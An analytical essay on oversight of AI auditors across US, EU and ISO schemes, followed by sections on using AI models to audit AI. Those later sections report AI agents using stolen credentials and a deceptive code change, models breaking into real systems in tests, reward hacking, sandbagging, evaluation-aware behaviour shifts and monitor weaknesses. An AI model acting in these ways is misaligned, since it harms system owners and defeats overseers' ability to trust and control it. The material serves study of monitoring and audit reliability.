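The US federal government made outside scrutiny harder by not publishing the voluntary framework under which it can examine the most capable AI models before their wider release. The framework followed from an executive order of June 2, 2026. Twenty-eight advocacy groups from the left and the right asked President Trump on September 9 to release it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret for national security, but wanted to know the standards and the procedure. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest developers could put smaller ones at a disadvantage and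 lead to capture.

A White House official gave Curi a different view, saying that the companies know the most about AI and understand what the framework requires, and that it was up to them to agree on what they wanted. The White House preferred that the industry find ways to police itself.

Secrecy is reasonable for the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, but it is much harder to justify for the standard. The PCAOB keeps its choice of audits secret but publishes the rules that auditors have to follow, and the government could do the same for AI. Without a published standard to compare decisions with, neither critics who suspect favouritism nor officials who treated every company fairly can prove their case.

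## Who checks AI auditors under current laws and standards?

New York City publishes its rules for audits of hiring software, so outsiders can check the city's enforcement against them. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, did this in December 2025 and found the enforcement poor. That review is probably the closest thing so far to a completed meta-review in AI auditing. Newer laws and agreements in Illinois, California, Washington and Europe leave many of the same gaps, although a few give someone real power over the auditor.

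### One violation or seventeen

Many employers use software to rank or reject job applicants. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to have an independent auditor test such software every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If the software selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its published ratios are low, though other discrimination laws still apply.

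City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) disqualifies an auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the software being audited, or who has a job with or a financial interest in the employer or the vendor during the audit. It doesn't require auditors to hold a licence.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe how the state comptroller's staff examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls, and re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The companies' names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union.

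The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

Some of the 17 may not be real violations, but even if half were mistakes, the department would have caught only about one in eight or nine of the rest. The city declined to investigate them all fully, so the true number is unknown. The comptroller's staff also seem to have worked from the published documents, which can show that a figure is missing but not that it is wrong. Nobody repeated the auditors' calculations on the original data, whereas in Gujarat engineering colleges repeated the pollution readings.

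The department had a workbook for these reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither and said it was short of resources. This looks like underfunded and unskilled inspection, which an outsider can easily mistake for capture, but there is no sign that employers had captured the department.

The test calls to the city's 311 hotline were a seeded test of the complaints system. Three-quarters of them never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department relied mostly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. It told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this offers little reassurance because most complaints were not reaching it.

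The city agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, seek technical advice and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations when no one has complained. The comptroller can publish criticism but can't force the city to do either.

The 32 companies were also among the more cooperative, since they had published something. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search of 391 employers' websites that found only 18 audit reports. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies. Even a flawless review of every published audit would miss an employer that should have published one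 and didn't.

### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

Illinois passed the first American law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later. California and New York have similar safety laws without an audit requirement.

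Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. Once a year, an auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. This is an audit in the strict sense because it compares the developer's conduct with a standard, but the developer writes most of that standard itself. A company that promises little in its framework will therefore find it easier to pass than one that promises a lot.

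The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor who owns the developer's shares, but not one who hopes to be hired again next year. It is also unclear whether valuable free use of a developer's models, which METR has accepted, would count as a financial interest.

Developers could have a strong incentive to find a lenient auditor. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and an honest audit may give the attorney general the evidence. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the law can cover, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The damage to its reputation might cost it much more.

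Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have technical expertise in AI safety. Accountants have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, since accountants may not understand the models and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence.

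The checks on auditors are weakest after the audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that the state Senate passed, penalises only developers. It doesn't license auditors, fine them for careless reports, or arrange for anyone to repeat part of their work. An auditor who lied could still face an ordinary fraud case, but the state may have trouble getting the evidence. The developer sends the state a redacted report, and anything more the state requests may also be redacted. The text would keep an auditor's working papers confidential if they reached the state, but it doesn't require the auditor to hand them over. The PCAOB's inspectors, by comparison, start with the working papers.

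The law does provide some protection. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, name everyone who worked on the audit, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer must describe the kind of information it has redacted and explain why, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted. It must also keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so that a later investigation could examine it. Large developers pay the state's costs of running the scheme, and they could fund back-checks the same way if the legislature ever requires them.

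### California registers auditors

California, by contrast, will control who may call themselves an AI auditor, but it hasn't required developers to hire one. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation.

AB 1405 requires anyone who offers or carries out an AI audit covered by the law to join a state registry first, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A summary on CalMatters, written before the bill became law, contains rules that Illinois lacks. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while working on its audit, or take on an audit if any financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The state can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the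 attorney general.

A ban on job talks during an audit makes sense, given how patent examiners and credit analysts favoured their future employers. But auditors could easily get around it by waiting until the audit ends to discuss a job. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the prospect of a job can influence an overseer even without an offer.

The second law, SB 813, is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says it will establish "independent verification organizations" with suitable expertise and credible methods. A California Assembly analysis of the bill defines them as auditors that a state agency has recognised as able to judge whether a system substantially exceeds the legal minimum. The state would therefore have ordinary registered auditors and a smaller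 group of recognised ones. This is a form of accreditation, but its value will depend on whether the agency ever checks an auditor's work after the first approval, which Europe's medical-device certifiers also had.

Virginia, which is further behind, has asked a legislative commission to study licences for AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on several of these bills, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

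### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised strong internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

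Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism behind it.

The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles what the auditor will check. That might work well if the auditor then insists on demanding standards. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work, which was part of the problem with Arthur Andersen and Enron.

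The accord also doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, because the accord doesn't say who qualifies or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, and an independent review of the auditors' work. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the criticism is correct. A company could satisfy the accord's wording by hiring a firm that examined one minor control and found it in order.

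Congress has not filled the gap. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. A federal law could also affect Illinois. Under the Senate's text, a developer may follow a federal standard instead of the state's if the federal one requires audits that are at least substantially equivalent. If the state agency accepted weak federal audit rules as equivalent, the Illinois audits might become weaker too.

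### Europe can fine the certifier

The European Union's AI Act uses notified bodies, the same kind of certifier that approves medical devices. A national authority assesses each certifier, supervises it and can withdraw its status. The European Commission can investigate a certifier whose competence it doubts, and can suspend or withdraw the certifier's status itself if the national authority fails to act.

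The Act also lets member states fine a certifier that breaches its main duties, including those on independence and competence. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Neither the Illinois law nor the White House accord has a comparable penalty. If a breach is discovered, a certifier that earns €100 million a year could lose far more than it would gain from pleasing one client.

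Certifiers will check only a small share of AI systems, however. The Act lets the makers of most "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, check their own compliance. A maker of biometric systems, such as face recognition, needs a certifier mainly if it has not followed approved European standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device generally goes through the existing checks for that product. New York City, by contrast, requires employers to have an outside auditor check their hiring software.

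A company that needs a certifier normally chooses and pays one. The exception is certain biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities, where a public authority does the certifier's job. This fits the pattern that Stein and colleagues found in other industries where the evidence is sensitive.

The rules for certifiers have applied since August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that timetable, supervisors would be overseeing certifiers well before the certifiers had done much work.

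The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, or appoint independent experts to do so. Certifiers don't review these models. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine their developers. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The possibility of an increase makes a weak appeal riskier than in most systems, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks a fine is too light, because the court hears the case only if the developer brings it.

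### What platform audits have shown

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of the same trend.

The European rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before it, and must promise not to do so in the year after. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Its payment may not depend on the result, although the platform still picks the auditor.

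In 2021, while the law was still a proposal, the legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned of "audit capture". They argued that a few very large platforms would buy all the audits, which would give them power over the firms competing for the work. An accountant with 200 small clients can risk offending one, but an audit firm with three platform clients of equal size would put a third of its platform income at risk, and the other two clients may notice how it behaved. Credit rating agencies had the same problem with the handful of banks that issued complex securities.

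This argument applies even more strongly to frontier AI, where only six companies signed the White House accord. But platform audits have not yet shown how often auditors give in to the incentive it describes.

The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and the large accounting firms did much of the auditing. Many reports contained negative findings, but these do not rule out capture, because under the audit rules one failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 50 obligations and a 97 percent chance of passing each has only about a 22 percent chance of passing all of them. A lenient auditor could therefore give a negative opinion over a minor fault while being generous about the issues that matter most.

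Some auditors also declined to give an opinion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, because the Commission might soon contradict them, but readers probably wanted to know about those obligations most. Deloitte's review of Andersen left out the Enron audits under a similar rule.

Comparing what auditors wrote with what the Commission later proved would be a good test. In December 2025, for example, the Commission fined X €120 million over the design of its blue checkmarks, its advertising database and researchers' access to data. Such comparisons could cover only the obligations that the auditors were willing to assess, and there may be few of those for some time.

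The Commission can demand information from the auditors as well as the platforms. It can fine an auditor for giving false or misleading answers, but it has no specific power to do so for an overly generous opinion.

### Accreditation by watching an audit

Companies can also ask a private firm to certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifying firms' competence and impartiality and for how they plan and carry out audits.

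National accreditation bodies use such standards to decide which firms to recognise. They read some of a firm's files and send someone to watch its auditors at work. They can suspend or withdraw accreditation, and they evaluate one another through international agreements. On paper, this is the longest chain of reviewers in AI auditing, running from a company's managers to foreign accreditation bodies.

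These reviewers mostly look at systems for managing AI, so Michael Power's objection to auditing applies. A company can have clear responsibilities, careful records and a certificate, and still release a dangerous model. Auditors also know when an accreditor is watching, so they will probably be more careful than usual. Repeating a few finished audits without warning would be a better check.

Accreditation is voluntary too, and firms without it can still sell certificates. Certifiers pay the accreditors' fees, which could recreate the client-pays problem one level higher. The EU limits this risk by allowing each country only one national accreditation body and barring these bodies from competing. In the United States, several accreditors compete for certifiers' business.

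### Who holds power over the auditor

The table describes the appointment of auditors and what can happen to bad ones. The last column covers penalties of any kind, including those on the audited company.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who accredits | Who re-performs the work | Who can punish the auditor | Who can challenge a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer or software vendor | Employer or vendor | Nobody | Nobody; the comptroller reread 32 companies' published audits once | Nobody under this law | Employer, if too heavy; nobody, if too light |
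| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody under this law | Developer or attorney general, by appealing the court's decision |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Normally the developer | State agency | Nobody routinely; the agency can investigate | State agency, by removal from the registry | Probably the auditor, in court; no special route for others |
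| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | No penalties exist |
| EU AI Act certifiers | Developer, with exceptions for police and migration | Developer | National authority | Nobody routinely; the Commission can investigate a certifier | National authority, by fine or withdrawal; Commission, by withdrawal | Certifier or developer, if too heavy; no set route, if too light |
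| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | Nobody | Nobody; the Commission can investigate the platform | Commission, but only for misleading it or obstructing its inquiries | Platform or auditor, but the court may raise the fine |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Company | Company | National accreditation body | Nobody; accreditors read files and watch some audits | Accreditation body, by suspension or withdrawal | Certifier can appeal; others can only complain |

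The company under audit nearly always chooses and pays its auditor, and no scheme includes routine back-checks. Gujarat's reformers changed who chose and paid auditors and introduced back-checks at the same time. An EU fine of €15 million may do little to deter a certifier if nobody repeats its tests.

Illinois has an unexpected advantage in the last column because its attorney general has to ask a court for a penalty, and either side can appeal the amount. But nobody else can sue under the law, so if the attorney general settles for too little or never brings a case, the people at risk cannot challenge that decision.

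### An oversight board for AI audits

Several proposals would give AI auditors a supervisor. Raji and colleagues favour an audit oversight board that would vet auditors and help them get access to companies' systems. These auditors would include outsiders the company didn't invite, such as journalists and academics, as well as paid professionals. A legal right of access would also relieve the pressure that Bak-Coleman says today's evaluators face to please companies.

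A right of access also needs limits, because an auditor could leak a model or sell a company's secrets. A board that approves auditors could make them follow security rules and exclude those who break them. That would give the board a lot of power over critics, and an industry that captured it could keep out the most troublesome ones. Publishing the reasons for every refusal and letting rejected auditors appeal to a court would reduce that danger.

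Brundage and colleagues focus on professional audits with deep access to confidential information. Besides accreditation, they propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers would know from the level how much confidence an audit deserves. This would answer part of Desai's complaint, since a company could no longer present a brief, narrow audit as equivalent to a thorough one. Someone would still have to check that auditors had done the work required for the level they claimed.

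Some tools for more frequent checks already exist. Desai describes a joint product from the American accountants' association and the AI standards company AIUC that combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Repeated tests make it harder for a company to pass by behaving well only around an annual audit, but they are not back-checks if the same firm runs them each time.

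### Should licensed verifiers compete?

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of serious accidents, and license private firms to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy the services of one of these firms but could choose which. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

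This approach is attractive because a private firm can change its tests in a week and hire expert engineers at salaries that few governments can match. California's verification organisations are similar, although developers there don't have to use one.

One objection to regulatory markets is that developers may prefer the verifier that causes them the least trouble. Credit ratings and car inspections seem to have suffered from this kind of competition. Supporters reply that the government can deter leniency by threatening to revoke a verifier's licence. Whether this threat works depends on how likely the government is to notice. For example, if leniency brings a verifier $6 million a year in extra business and its licence is worth $20 million, the threat deters it only if the government has at least a 30 percent chance each year of catching it and revoking the licence.

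Judging verifiers by results is less likely to expose a lenient one where disasters are rare. Suppose each client of a strict verifier has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident every year, and each client of a lenient verifier has a 2 percent chance. If each verifier has four clients, the lenient one has a 67 percent chance of going five years without an accident, compared with 82 percent for the strict one. The government could learn almost nothing from a clean record, so it would have to plant faults or repeat some of the tests. That would require much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

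Concern for their reputation may not discipline AI auditors where laws and standards do not. The Transparency Coalition argues that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, citing Arthur Andersen. But KPMG survived the leaked inspection lists and the collapse of Carillion. Andersen's clients left after prosecutors charged the firm with a crime, and it is currently unclear who would bring a comparable case against an AI auditor, or under which law.

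## Can AI systems check auditors and critics?

None of the main AI audit schemes includes routine back-checks, probably in part because repeating an audit takes about as much skilled labour as the original. An AI model could do much of that labour cheaply. It could reread an auditor's evidence, look for faults the auditor missed, or judge whether a critic's complaints are justified.

Evaluators and companies already use AI for similar work, because AI agents now produce more text than people can read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that staff had "really no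 choice but to ask another astra" (an OpenAI model) to read or use the first one's output. The researcher thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier.

### How METR used AI to investigate AI

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, each recording everything one agent did, along with its written reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that AI models process. Even if they averaged only a million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read the transcripts.

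The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI eventually raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR spent the roughly $400,000 of free model use it had accepted on this work. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings.

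Wijk and colleagues report the errors they caught. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make the attackers' conduct look better than it was. The investigators expect that they missed other errors.

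They spot-checked the agents' work by hand where they could. They also took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board. They checked their reconstructed timeline against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. Checks like these work well for counts and dates, but it is much harder to check whether an AI agent has fairly described another agent's motives, so the report's anecdotes are probably less reliable than its numbers.

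The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but they could not have done a similar investigation by hand in the time they had.

An AI search can miss incidents, as Anthropic found in 2026. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while preparing files for an outside review by METR, which had not yet begun.

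Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test. A reviewer that catches only 70 percent of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

### How many faults AI auditors catch

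A better test needs many transcripts for which people already know the right answer. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used transcripts that METR had collected from AI agents working on software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of them for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave the transcripts to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and compared the models' verdicts with the human labels.

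Hall and Thompson looked at two kinds of misbehaviour. In reward hacking, an agent cheats to get a high score. For example, one OpenAI model was supposed to write a program for a coding contest, but changed the scoring function so that every answer would pass. All the AI auditors caught this. In sandbagging, an agent hides how capable it is. With the threshold set so that the auditors wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging.

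These results are good, but a 5 percent false-alarm rate is a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with these error rates would flag 16 of them, along with 49 transcripts that contain none, which is about three false alarms for every real case. If Claude had made mistakes at that rate in Anthropic's wider search, it would have raised about 460,000 false alarms. An auditor can raise fewer by flagging only the clearest cases, but then it misses more real ones.

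Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Someone who knows the auditor's error rates can correct for them. In the example, the auditor flags 65 transcripts out of 1,000, so

share that is bad = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

which is the right answer. The correction is fragile when misbehaviour is rare, however. If the auditor's false-alarm rate on these transcripts is really 4 percent, it flags about 55, and the formula gives 0.7 percent instead of 2. If the true share were 20 percent, the same mistake would matter much less, because the formula would still give about 19.

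The catch rates may also not carry over to real audits, because the sandbagging was mostly artificial. Researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instruction from its written reasoning. Agents may become harder to monitor, too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

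### Critics of critics

One way to deal with false alarms is critique of critiques, in which one model looks for faults in a piece of work and a second checks which of the reported faults are real.

OpenAI showed in 2024 why the second step might be necessary. It trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code, partly by having people insert bugs and describe them as if they had just found them. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs, which could lead a person to change code that already worked. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it caught alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones than it did.

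Judging a critique should be easier than finding the fault when the critique points to something specific. If a critic claims that a program crashes when a user enters a zero, the judge can check by entering a zero. In 2025, Xueru Wen and colleagues tested people and AI models and reported encouraging evidence that judging a critique can be easier than writing one. They also suggested that the advantage might continue at further levels, with critiques of critiques of critiques.

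METR's investigation provides a discouraging example of one AI checking another. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that summarised this didn't make clear that it was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, and it thought the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it. The second agent could not simply test the claim. It had to interpret the same long transcript, and like the first, it leaned towards understating the deception.

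Adding judges also stops helping at some point, even if they are independent of one another. In the earlier example, the first auditor missed 4 bad transcripts and raised 49 false alarms, for a total of 53 errors. Suppose a judge reviews the flags and correctly dismisses 80 percent of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses 10 percent of the real cases. This leaves about 15 errors. A second judge with the same error rates reduces them to 9. A third hardly makes a difference, and a fourth makes things slightly worse, because by then almost no false alarms are left and each judge still wrongly dismisses some real cases. None of the judges can recover the 4 cases that the auditor never flagged, because finding those requires someone to check transcripts that passed.

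### When the judge resembles the judged

This calculation assumes that the judges make different mistakes, which is unlikely if they are copies of the same model or closely related ones. Such judges would be prone to the shared failures that also make extra layers of human review less useful.

The crudest form of this problem is favouritism. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models gave a transcript a higher rating when told that Claude had written it. Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, showed measurable favouritism. Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 gave less than 0.2 extra points on a 10-point scale, and Sonnet 4.6 fell between these two and Haiku 4.5.

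The stronger models hardly responded to the name, but a judge could ignore the name and still prefer work that resembles its own, or miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' capability. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore help less than one would hope.

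METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of its analysis of the attack, and about 5 percent of the agents involved ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. Hall and Thompson plan to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company, but their first test mainly dealt with accuracy.

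An evaluator can get some idea of the problem by giving the same transcripts to models from several companies and having people read the ones on which the models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may all have missed the same thing, so people should also read a random sample of the transcripts that every model passed.

### Putting one agent in charge

AI reviewers often work in teams, and METR's analysis agents commonly managed large groups of sub-agents. An earlier paper, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that teams of AI agents can behave less ethically than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined why and tried several remedies, including having the agents check one another.

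In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Either a single agent wrote the program, or a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

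Mutual critique did not reliably close the gap, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. In these tests, separate reviewers, fellow coders or the project manager had to approve each piece of work before it counted as finished. A group chat helped only some of the models.

In the best remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one coder became the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. With this remedy, teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, it worked for four of the five models and partly for the fifth. Naming a safety lead without writing the specification was less reliable.

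Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice the harm, and to fix it if they noticed it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but for much less on the news task. The evidence for this explanation also came from an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the transcripts and recorded what the agents had done. It knew beforehand how each program had performed. Although it had to support its findings with quotations, knowing that a program had missed many patients might still have made it more likely to see carelessness.

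All of the teams used Claude models, and none was doing an audit. But an AI audit could easily go wrong in the same way. If 50 agents each read one batch of transcripts and other agents review their summaries, perhaps no agent will check whether the final report is right or whether a batch is missing. It seems sensible to make one agent, or better, one person, responsible for both checks. The lead should have authority over the report but not over the company's system, because an auditor that repairs the system would later be checking its own work.

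### Planting faults for AI reviewers

Seeded tests are in some ways easier to run on AI reviewers than on people. A human inspector will remember a file after seeing it once, but a tester can give an AI model the same file a hundred times, with and without the planted fault, and the model will have no memory of the earlier runs. UK AISI did something similar with real faults when it checked an AI monitor against examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases the monitor misses. Because the monitor misses some, the institute treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum.

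Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and this suspicion can change what they do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

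Two experiments give some idea of the effect:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed. peralice calls the work very tentative.
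- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that simply telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, and a false description changed them in the opposite direction from a true one. They also found that all six models they studied did *worse* in safety tests than in comparable real use.

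These experiments tested models doing tasks, not models reviewing someone else's work. A reviewer's job is to find faults, so it already knows what a seeded test is for. Suspecting that any file might be a test is useful if it leads the reviewer to read every file carefully, just as it helps airport inspectors not to know which bombs on the screen are fake.

The test fails if the reviewer can tell planted faults from real ones. Suppose it recognises the planted ones and reports 95 percent of them but only 60 percent of the real ones. The tester will record a score of 95 percent and have no reason to doubt it. To check for this, the tester can mix equal numbers of planted and real faults and ask a model to sort them. If the model is right about half the time, it probably can't tell the difference, at least when asked. Faults copied from real incidents should be harder to recognise than invented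 ones.

When an AI reviewer overlooks a planted fault, the failure is informative even if the reviewer suspected it was being tested. A similar case arose in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a UK AISI test and reasoned that they were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in reconstructions of the test that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid, and that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the setting is simulated.

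### No job offers, but still a supplier

An AI reviewer doesn't hope for a job at the company it is checking, and it doesn't tire as a person would by the thousandth file. If each review starts afresh, it also can't become friendly with the staff over several years. This removes some of the best-documented influences on human overseers, including the job prospects that made patent examiners more generous to their future employers.

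But every AI reviewer has a supplier, and the supplier may have a stake in the result. A company that wants a human inspector to be lenient has to offer something in return, whereas a company that makes the AI reviewer can retrain it to be lenient. Nobody has shown that an AI company has done this to influence an audit, but an outsider would have trouble detecting it, especially if the change affected only a few subjects.

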